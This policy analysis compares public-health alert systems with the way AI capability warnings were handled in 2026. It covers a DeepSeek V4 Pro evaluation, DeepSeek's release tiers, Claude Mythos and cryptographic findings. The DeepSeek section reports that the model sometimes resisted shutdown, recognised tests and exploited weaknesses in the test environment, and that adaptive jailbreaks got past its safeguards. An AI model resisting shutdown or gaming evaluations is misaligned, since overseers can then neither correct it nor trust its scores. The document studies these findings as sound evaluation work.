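The lower figure for delivered text messages is less reliable. The second analysis excluded 407 of the 651 interviews in the text group, but in 148 of those 407 (36%) the person had named the topic correctly. Because only 3% of the control group did, many of the excluded people had probably received the message. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that contact lists fail than that doctors forget text messages.

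In a related study, *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (2013), Baseman, Revere and colleagues used the data from one site, King County (which includes Seattle), to examine whether people who received more messages remembered fewer of them. They counted how many other messages the local health department had emailed to each of 528 participants around the time of each trial message.

Each additional message per week was associated with a 41.2% fall in the odds of recalling the trial message's content (95% confidence interval 13% to 61%). Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so the fall in the percentage who remember is smaller. If 60% of people would recall a message, the odds are 1.5. Cutting those odds by 41.2% gives about 0.88, which means about 47% would recall it.

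This result needs more caution than the trial's because the researchers did not control how many messages each person received. Most of the variation came from whether people had joined the health department's email lists, and the 24% who had joined may differ from the rest in other ways. Subscribers averaged only about 0.3 to 1.1 messages a week, depending on the round, so the estimate is a poor guide to a crisis with several messages a day. Still, across the four rounds, recall was lowest in the one with the most other messages and highest in the one with the fewest.

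The participants were also volunteers. Only 530 of the 7,281 eligible professionals in King County had enrolled, and people who join a study of health messages are probably more attentive to them than most. Their memories were not always reliable. Of those who recognised the real topic only after a prompt, 28% also claimed to remember a topic the interviewers had invented. But none of the messages announced an emergency, and doctors might pay closer attention to one that did. The trial measured memory and did not show whether anyone treated a patient differently as a result.

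Alert fatigue is a particular risk for a network like HAN, because a doctor may get the same warning from CDC, the state, the county and an employer. In a Utah survey cited by Baseman and colleagues, most of the primary care providers said they received an overwhelming amount of email during the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. They wanted fewer, shorter messages with more local relevance. If an AI safety body warned about every capable new open-weight model, its readers could stop paying attention for the same reason.

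### The pause of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Donald Trump took office, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees CDC, halted most public communications by its agencies. CIDRAP's *Scope of the communications hold on federal health agencies expands* describes a memo from the acting secretary, Dorothy Fink, that required a presidential appointee to review and approve documents until 1 February. The halt affected HAN advisories.

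CDC did not publish that week's issue of its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which was to have covered bird flu on American farms. Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University called this "a radical departure from protocol" in NPR's *Under communications freeze, CDC updates some important health data but not others* (2025). SHEA, a professional society of hospital epidemiologists, protested in *HHS External Communications Pause Prevents Critical Updates on Current Public Health Threats* that HHS had also halted Health Alert Network advisories.

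A former HHS official pointed out in *Trump Administration Puts Freeze on Release of Health Info From Government Agencies* that new administrations often pause agency communications. Fink also allowed exceptions for communications affecting "critical health, safety, environmental, financial, or national security functions", which seems to describe HAN alerts. But somebody had to decide whether each message qualified, and for an official in the first week of a new administration it was safer to wait. An HHS spokesperson later said that the pause was easing as the department took on more staff, according to HealthExec's *HHS offers update on comms pause as rapid policy shifts continue*. This suggests that a shortage of people with the authority to approve messages may have been part of the problem.

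By early February CDC was sending HAN messages again, including one about an Ebola outbreak in Uganda. The direct harm from the stoppage is hard to estimate. CDC had sent only five messages in the ten weeks from malaria advisory 494 to RSV advisory 498, and at that rate a two-week stoppage would delay one message. States and cities could still issue their own alerts, but they would often have lacked the national data to base them on.

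In 2026 CDC still describes HAN as its primary method of sharing urgent information. CDC decides whether and when to send a message, but its superiors can insist on approving the text. Such a requirement had already stopped Canada's GPHIN from issuing alerts while its analysts were still working. An AI warning service inside a government department would face the same risk, especially if ministers also wanted to promote the country's AI companies.

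### What EU members must tell one another

The EU's Early Warning and Response System (EWRS) connects national health authorities with the European Commission and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). Its current legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2371* (2022), which covers threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin. The Commission owns and moderates the system, and ECDC runs the software, according to ECDC's *Early Warning and Response System of the European Union (EWRS)*.

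Under Article 19, an authority must post an alert when a threat affects or may affect more than one member state and requires or may require a coordinated EU response. The threat must also be unusual for the time and place, or be likely to cause significant illness or death, grow quickly, or exceed what a country can handle.

These criteria resemble the four questions that countries must answer before notifying WHO, but the EU requires cross-border relevance. A serious and unusual event confined to one country would be notifiable to WHO but might not meet the EU's criteria. The Regulation closes most of this gap by requiring a member state that notifies WHO of a possible international emergency to post an EWRS alert at the same time, if the threat is of a kind the Regulation covers. This rule applies until the two systems are fully interoperable.

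The deadline comes from older rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/253* (2017). A member state or the Commission must post the alert without delay, and no later than 24 hours after it "first became aware of the threat". Even if information is missing, the authority must post what it has, explain how the threat meets the criteria and add the rest later as comments. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/220* (2026) amended this decision, but it mainly concerns how governments consult one another after an alert, so the 24-hour limit probably still applies unchanged.

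This is a stricter deadline than WHO's, which starts only when a country has finished assessing an event. In principle, an EU government can't gain time by prolonging its assessment, though there is still room to argue about when it became aware of a *serious cross-border* threat rather than a few odd cases. According to the European Commission's *Surveillance and early warning*, the Commission posted the first EWRS alert about the COVID-19 virus on 9 January 2020. WHO had described the Wuhan cluster on its secure site for governments on 5 January. The four-day gap looks like a breach if the Commission knew of a serious threat by the 5th, but not if it became aware of one only when China announced a new coronavirus on the 9th.

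The Commission was able to post that alert itself, without waiting for any government. This differs from the WHO rules, which place the duty to notify on the country where the event happens and impose only a narrow duty to report dangers abroad. In the EU, the duty falls on any member state that becomes aware of a threat meeting the criteria, wherever it began. Such a rule would suit downloadable weights well, since whoever finds a danger and the developer may be in different countries.

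### After the alert

The authority that posts an alert sends what it knows about the agent, how it spreads, how to detect it and what has been done so far, and must update this as new data arrive. Others add to this information. The Commission can then arrange a risk assessment by the EU agency for that kind of hazard: ECDC for infections, the food safety authority for contaminated food, the chemicals agency for many chemical threats. If terrorists or criminals may be responsible, Europol, the EU's police agency, helps. If the hazard falls outside every agency's remit, the Commission provides an ad hoc assessment. *Preparedness, surveillance and scientific recommendations* (Hofmann, 2025) lists joint assessments by several agencies among the functions ECDC plans to support.

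National authorities must receive a risk assessment 24 hours before the Commission publishes it, unless publication is too urgent to wait. Ministries can use the day to brief hospitals and prepare answers for the press. An AI warning system could also give advance notice, with the length depending on how long the defence takes. A software maintainer, for example, would usually need more than a day to write and test a patch.

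The 2017 decision also requires whoever posted an alert to deactivate it when the conditions that justified it no longer exist, but only after every member state concerned has agreed. This stops a government from closing the alert on its own outbreak while a neighbour is still finding cases. For an alert about an AI model with downloadable weights, those conditions might never cease, and an alert that can't be closed would eventually need some lower, standing level.

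EWRS sends ordinary alerts to the whole group, but it also has a selective messaging function that reaches only the countries involved. The Regulation lets authorities use this function only for tracing people who may have been infected and for medical evacuations, where they have to exchange names and health data. They may not use it to warn a few trusted governments privately. Each message must refer to an earlier alert, and the system erases personal data within 14 days.

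### A closed group and a national broadcast

That group is closed but large. In a 2010 opinion, the European Data Protection Supervisor said it included more than a hundred authorities in the member states, as well as users at the Commission, ECDC and WHO. A channel of this size can keep an early, uncertain report out of the newspapers for a while, which makes it easier for a government to share one. It would be a poor place to share the exact method of getting a model to write attack code, because a single leak would expose the method.

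CDC can publish HAN messages in full and let anyone forward them, because the news that RSV is rising in Florida doesn't help anyone spread it. A broadcast warning about an AI capability would have to leave more out, because the details that help a maintainer find a flaw may also help an attacker.

The EU's approach is stronger where a government might prefer to say nothing. Member states have accepted a legal duty to raise alerts by a deadline, and if one holds back, the others or the Commission can raise the alert. The duty has an exception that would matter more for AI than for disease. Under the EU treaties, as the Regulation's preamble recalls, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A health ministry could seldom invoke this exception for a measles outbreak, but a government might well invoke it to avoid alerting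 its partners if its intelligence service had found a model that could break into power stations.

EWRS also alerts only national authorities, so each country has to pass the warning on to its hospitals and laboratories through its own network. A small member state with a poor contact list can receive an alert within a day and then take a week to reach its doctors. HAN covers this later stage. Governments sharing warnings about AI would need both a system like EWRS to reach one another and one like HAN to reach software maintainers and DNA-synthesis companies at home.

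Most of the world is outside the EU's system, and even a close neighbour can't count on access. Britain lost its regular access when it left the EU. Under the trade agreement that followed, the two sides must inform each other of serious health threats that could spread between them. But according to the UK government's *UK focal point communications protocol on serious cross-border threats to health*, Britain must request access to EWRS in writing for each threat, and the EU "may" grant it. CDC writes its messages for American clinicians but posts them on a public website, where officials in any country can read them.

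## A finding about released weights: the DeepSeek-V4-Pro evaluation of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Concordia put the report on its website, where officials in any country could read it, as they can read the CDC's health messages. It had tested the version that SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists as released on 13 August, so people had been able to download the model for 104 days when the report came out.

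The results were too mild to cause a panic, so the case is a fair guide to what an evaluator and a developer do by default when someone measures the danger of weights that are already public.

### An assessment the developer paid for

DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. These terms remove the most obvious ways of pressuring an evaluator, though a consultancy may still hope that its client will hire it again.

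The report runs to 84 pages and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 measured how it tends to behave, and seven measured how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with three rivals: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

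Concordia rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. Concordia was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology.

In cybersecurity, the model can help a user find and exploit software flaws, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. It can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and it struggled with scenarios that needed many steps. Since GLM-5.3 was already available to download, a software maintainer who had prepared for that model probably had little more to do.

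The biology results are harder to interpret. The model beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might help people who lack the knowledge with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These tasks are "dual-use", meaning they matter for both legitimate research and weapons. Le Monde Informatique notes that the results do not establish that the model could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon. However, a novice might need help with only one or two stages.

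The model showed extensive knowledge of chemistry but did not match the strongest tested models on difficult reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than those of the April version. On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had little ability to replicate or improve itself, but that it sometimes resisted shutdown, more often when it ran without DeepSeek's safeguards.

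### With and without DeepSeek's safeguards

The filters on DeepSeek's servers apply to its website and its application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests, but not to downloaded copies of the model. Concordia therefore tested the model with and without additional guardrails.

Without the guardrails, the model broke safety rules much more often. Concordia also used adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to get around the model's refusals and changes the approach after each failure. These lowered the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

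Suppose, using invented numbers, that a downloaded copy of the model scores 90 for safety when nobody is attacking it, and a jailbreak lowers that to 40. If the hosted version's guardrails add 30 points, it scores 70 under the same attack. DeepSeek can also improve the hosted version's filters the next day, while the downloaded copy stays at 40.

FAR.AI, an American research group, had already described the April version's safeguards as brittle. Its *Security Stress Test* points out that once someone shares a method for bypassing a released model's safeguards, people can keep using that method indefinitely.

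Concordia concluded that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky to deploy. This is true, but it matters more for unskilled attackers than for skilled ones. A skilled group can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, so it would probably choose the most capable one. Someone with little skill is more likely to use whichever model is easiest to get harmful help from. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so running a private copy takes a server with several specialist chips. Most home computers can't run it, but people can rent such servers.

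Concordia's method leaves a larger uncertainty. It tested V4 Pro through an API, so it couldn't retrain the weights. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might before judging how dangerous it was. Concordia did check its logs for capability tests the model had refused, since refusals could make it look less capable than it was. But its results still describe the model as DeepSeek released it, and a fine-tuned copy might do better.

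The model also often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in standard tests of shutdown resistance, and Concordia advised caution about those results. If the model behaved better when it recognised a test, its safety scores would be too high. The model sometimes looked for the answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Such shortcuts could inflate the capability scores, though Concordia found few exact shortcuts.

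### Who heard, and when

DeepSeek knew about the tests because it was paying for them. Concordia's summary does not include the date the company first saw the results. Concordia gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings, which made them more independent but may have removed a chance to catch errors. WHO gives a country that chance before posting about its outbreak.

The summary does not mention notifying the Chinese authorities or any other foreign government, before or after publication, though somebody may have told them privately. China has rules on reporting cyber incidents, but a test score does not clearly count as one. Chinese officials may have learned of the findings at the same time as everyone else.

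The findings then spread through the press. The South China Morning Post covered the report on Saturday 28 November, three days after publication, and DeepSeek did not respond to its request for comment, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). Le Monde Informatique, a French trade publication, covered it on Monday 30 November for managers deciding whether to run such models on their own machines. An IT manager at a hospital in Lyon could have learned of the findings within five days of publication, but only by reading a website that covered them.

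Concordia offered its evidence to developers, companies that deploy models, researchers and policymakers. It said strong safeguards and continued adversarial testing are essential for open-weight models. The summary does not ask particular defenders to act, such as DNA-synthesis companies to tighten their screening or health ministries to check their laboratories. The CDC's RSV advisory, by contrast, gave doctors numbered instructions and doses.

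An urgent alert would probably have been a mistake because stronger open models already existed. But a short notice to biosecurity officials would have taken little effort, and the biology results affected people who don't usually read evaluations of AI models. The notice could have described the kinds of laboratory work the model helps with and left out the prompts Concordia used.

Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately so that it can write a patch before the flaw becomes public. Private notice to the developer is less useful once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the developer can't repair those copies. DeepSeek could have used such notice to strengthen its own filters and improve its next model, but defenders outside the company had more use for any advance warning.

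The findings were also becoming dated when they appeared, because DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on 17 October. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, published tests of it later that month, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and ran 34 evaluations through the public API. It reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the week after its release on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A group that needs no contract can evidently publish faster, but Fangcun mainly tested how the model behaves as an agent, while Concordia also covered biology and chemistry.

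Public reports like these are recent in China. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of serious risks without disclosing its scope or timing. Experts attributed such discretion to Beijing's wariness about AI dangers and companies' fear of damaging market confidence. By November 2026, Tencent was having two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release, when finding a problem is more useful than it is 104 days afterwards.

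### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December, eight days after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which it had probably been preparing for some time. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy refers to red lines from a framework Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so DeepSeek's outside evaluator also helped write the standards the company uses.

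DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, but it now requires a separate approval to do so. A model that passes for the website and API does not automatically pass for download. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, then puts it in one of three tiers:

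| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

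DeepSeek assigns the tiers by area because a model with average overall scores can still be among the most dangerous in one field. The red lines mark risks the company considers unacceptable. If a model's remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Comparing a model with existing open models makes some sense, because withholding it denies attackers little if they can already download something stronger. On Concordia's results, V4 Pro would fall into L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it again under the new policy without asking the committee. Concordia's warning about weak safeguards would not by itself move the model to a higher tier, because the tiers depend on capability.

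The weakness is that the standard changes when other companies release better open models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 68 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open model that scores 70, perhaps after much less scrutiny, the DeepSeek model moves to L1, although it is no less dangerous. Wallace and colleagues had the same worry about judging gpt-oss against existing open models.

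DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring its risk estimates to record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as what it adds beyond existing models, according to the fullest account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). It is unclear how much weight the company will give to the cumulative contribution. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

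### Testing without safeguards, and who decides

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas with the filters on its servers switched off. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) explains that this is meant to approximate the model outsiders will receive.

This sensible requirement would catch a model that looks safe only because of the company's filters. But switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, and the accounts of the policy do not describe any fine-tuning to remove them or to strengthen dangerous skills. Unless DeepSeek also does this fine-tuning, its tests will reflect how the model behaves when first downloaded better than what it can do after people have had six months to modify it.

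The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

Still, the company makes the final decision on its own product, much as a government decides whether to notify WHO of an outbreak on its territory. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model ready and a competitor is about to release something similar.

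### Nobody to call after release

After the weights are released, DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about its models and accept feedback through a published contact address, according to 程. With each release, it will also publish a model card that summarises the evaluations and gives the reasons for the release. Detailed accounts of the policy mention no commitment to warn governments, software maintainers or anyone else if a released model later proves more dangerous than expected. Reporters would probably have mentioned such a commitment, since it would have been new, but the full text may still contain one.

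The monitoring resembles event-based surveillance without the steps that follow it. If a researcher tells DeepSeek in March that a fine-tuned copy can now do something the December tests missed, the company has a way to receive the message. It would then have to decide whom to tell, how quickly and in how much detail, probably while worrying about its reputation. It could settle those questions in advance by naming a contact in each relevant government and setting a deadline counted from when the researcher's message arrives.

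A staged release could also help defenders. The policy requires DeepSeek to consider one for L2 models, and Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. If the first stage included organizations that can patch software or screen DNA orders, they would learn of the danger while DeepSeek still controlled the weights.

### When governments test a rival's models

Governments do not have to wait for a developer to commission tests. CAISI, the US testing centre, evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026, the month its preview came out, and found its capabilities to be about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed up to then. CAISI published its findings on its website, as it later did for GLM-5.3. Britain's AISI also published its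 July estimate of how far open models lag in cyber ability.

The eight-month gap CAISI reported covers general capability, while AISI's gap of four to seven months covers only hacking, so the difference between them does not show that DeepSeek was catching up. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro plots the best American models against the best Chinese ones, which mainly interests people following the contest between the two countries. AISI compared open models with closed ones and described the gap as time to prepare, which is more useful to a defender in Brazil or Kenya.

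Both agencies may also have briefed allies, maintainers or the developers in private, and such briefings need not leave any public trace.

Because the United States and China are rivals, each has reasons to discount what the other publishes. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the next warning was about safety or market share. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer warned against the concentration of the most advanced AI in American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026). People who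 share that concern may take a warning about open models as an argument for closed American ones.

An American official could be just as suspicious of a reassuring report that a Chinese developer had paid for. Concordia has some standing abroad. The European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, though that was not an endorsement of the V4 Pro results.

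Findings are more convincing when testers with different interests agree. Concordia in Beijing, FAR.AI in the United States and AISI in Britain all found that people could get round the safeguards of DeepSeek models. Concordia's finding is more credible because it was unwelcome to the client. Concordia's conclusion that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities trail those of the best open models suits DeepSeek better, so another tester should check it.

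Another government could make that check on the downloaded weights. Tests with guardrails are harder to repeat because they depend on filters that a provider can change at any time.

To repeat a test, however, a second government needs to know how the first one ran it. The wrong settings can hide a real ability, as they did in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, so a warning that gives only a score could lead an honest tester to conclude that there is no danger. A warning from a rival government should include the settings, the tools and the number of attempts. The more sensitive details would have to go through a closed channel.

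## Governments warned of AI capabilities in 2026: Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings

When Concordia published its findings about DeepSeek V4 Pro, anyone could already download the model. Twice in 2026, by contrast, American companies found something dangerous using models that only they held, so they could choose whom to tell and when. No international rule set the order of notification. The first time, Anthropic gave a group of mostly American companies a head start in fixing software flaws. The second time, Anthropic and OpenAI took weaknesses in encryption to the US government.

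### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model could also write working attacks. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published that July, states that the model had found the flaws and written the attacks autonomously.

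Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that write or protect widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations got access.

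This was a good way to reach defenders. A few companies maintain the software on most of the world's computers, and when one of them sends out a patch, a clinic in Kenya can receive it as an ordinary update even if nobody in the country has heard of Mythos. But this approach doesn't protect software that no partner maintains, such as a country's own tax system, or old machines that nobody updates. A government may have to step in in those cases, and it needs to know how serious the danger is.

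Governments got much less consistent access than the partners. Anthropic briefed American officials, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks foreign codes, was reportedly using the model in April. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, reportedly was not. Britain's AISI tested the model and reported that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The European Commission had to ask for access and was still discussing it with Anthropic in May. European bank supervisors questioned the banks they oversee about the risk, while JPMorgan Chase had access to the model.

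Outsiders also had trouble checking the claims, because most of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. For some, it published a hash, a short string that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. The hash doesn't let anyone verify a flaw on the day of the warning, but a company has less reason to exaggerate if it knows people will check later.

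The Five Eyes warning in June reached a wider audience but was much less specific. It told company boards to make sure their defences would hold up in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### The order of 12 June

The same month, the Commerce Department issued its directive restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

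Like the Omicron travel bans, the directive sorted people by country instead of by the risk they posed. A German hospital repairing its own software lost access, as did any German criminal. Both measures also had unintended effects. The travel bans delayed laboratory chemicals carried on passenger planes, and the directive cut off American customers as well as foreign ones.

This directive was meant to keep a capability inside the country, while a travel ban is meant to keep a danger out, often at the expense of the country that reported it. The directive also had a better chance of working, because Mythos 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled, whereas Omicron was already spreading in England when Britain stopped the flights. Governments that restrict travel are supposed to give WHO their public health reasons under Article 43 of the IHR, but Commerce had no comparable duty to explain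 the directive to the governments whose hospitals and banks lost access to the model.

The shutdown was temporary. AISI, part of a foreign government, was testing Mythos 5 by July, and Anthropic introduced newer versions of both models in November. An order like this is fairly easy to undo because the company still has the weights and can turn the service back on.

### Three sets of cryptographic findings

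The second warning concerned the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first use a public-key method, usually RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, to agree on a secret key and to prove the bank's identity. They then encrypt the data with a faster cipher such as AES. A large enough quantum computer could break both public-key methods, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Replacing the old methods everywhere will take years.

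AI companies produced three sets of findings in cryptography within about five months, and only the third was secret. In July, Anthropic described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic named both algorithms.

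Publication let other people check the work. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone given the code could see whether it recovered keys and forged signatures. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert still has to confirm that the proven theorem is the intended one.

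On 30 November, Anthropic published a second set of findings, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the leading post-quantum methods. The findings included a quantum attack that, by all accounts, nobody could carry out in practice.

The third set became public two days later, when NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

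### Who heard first

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in their own statement that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The next day, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October and Google had mostly stopped its own in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). OpenAI had also paused, and all three companies did so at the NSA's request. The agency may have had other reasons for asking, but it most likely knew about at least one discovery by October, a month or more before it told the public anything.

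Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he called the discovery new and valid. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA".

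Some companies also knew before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something." Cloudflare was one of eight large technology companies that endorsed the government's advice on 2 December.

| When | Who was told | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
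| Probably by October | US government | The findings themselves |
| By 2 December | Cloudflare | Some of the details |
| By 3 December | Britain, through the US | Enough to call the discovery valid |
| 2 December | The public | Some cryptography in use is affected |
| 3 December | The public | The discovery is separate from the lattice research |
| 5 December | The public | Two companies found mathematical weaknesses, which do not affect the new standards |

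Under the health rules, WHO sends a serious outbreak report to the focal points of all the parties. In this case, those who had the information passed it to those they trusted, and the US government decided which other governments would get it early. It may have briefed allies other than Britain. On 3 December, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended a fast switch to post-quantum methods (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), but it could have done so after reading the American press releases.

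The NSA, the first recipient, had a conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence by breaking other countries' codes, so a flaw in encryption that foreign ministries use is both a danger to report and an opportunity to exploit. The United States has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for spying. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this process is biased and asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that the agency used them. Still, a foreign government could reasonably wish that someone else had been told first, or at least at the same time. Health ministries have no comparable reason to conceal an outbreak in another country.

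### A week of mixed messages

The official advice of 2 December was hard to interpret. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, but the same day it joined the other two agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". These statements are compatible, since a job that takes years can be urgent to start even if no attack is imminent. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, made roughly this point when he called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. It would have helped if the agencies had said so themselves. The CDC's older labels for health messages at least showed readers whether they needed to act at once.

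Monday's research made things worse, because anyone who had read about a theoretical attack on the new encryption and was then told to adopt that encryption immediately had good reason to be confused. The two warnings were hard to tell apart because one didn't specify what had been discovered, and Whitehouse had to explain that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the published one.

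Investors also guessed, and bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on digital signatures, fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By the end of the week, a US official was assuring reporters that people didn't need to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Keeping the algorithm secret also worked poorly. Alongside its advice, the NSA had published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library, inferred from the methods it singled out that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken",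 though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are far from practical. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

None of this is confirmed. But if Valsorda was right, a hostile intelligence service could have worked out the same thing within a day or two, while an ordinary IT department had only rumours. Anyone deciding what to leave out of a warning also has to check the advice that goes with it, since a list of remedies can reveal the problem.

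### What another government could do

A government outside the circle could still act on the warning, because the remedy was public and the same for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. A ministry in Chile or Indonesia could list its systems that use RSA or elliptic curves and start replacing them. It had reason to hurry with long-lived secrets, because the NSA had pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

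A government that did not know which algorithm was affected could not easily decide which systems to convert first. A ministry might have 40 systems to convert, eight of which use the affected algorithm, and enough staff to convert ten a year. If it knows which algorithm is affected, it can convert those eight in the first year. If it doesn't know and picks systems at random, it will convert about two of the eight in the first year and probably won't reach the last one until the fourth. A real ministry would start with its most sensitive systems, which helps, but it would still spend effort on some that were in no particular danger.

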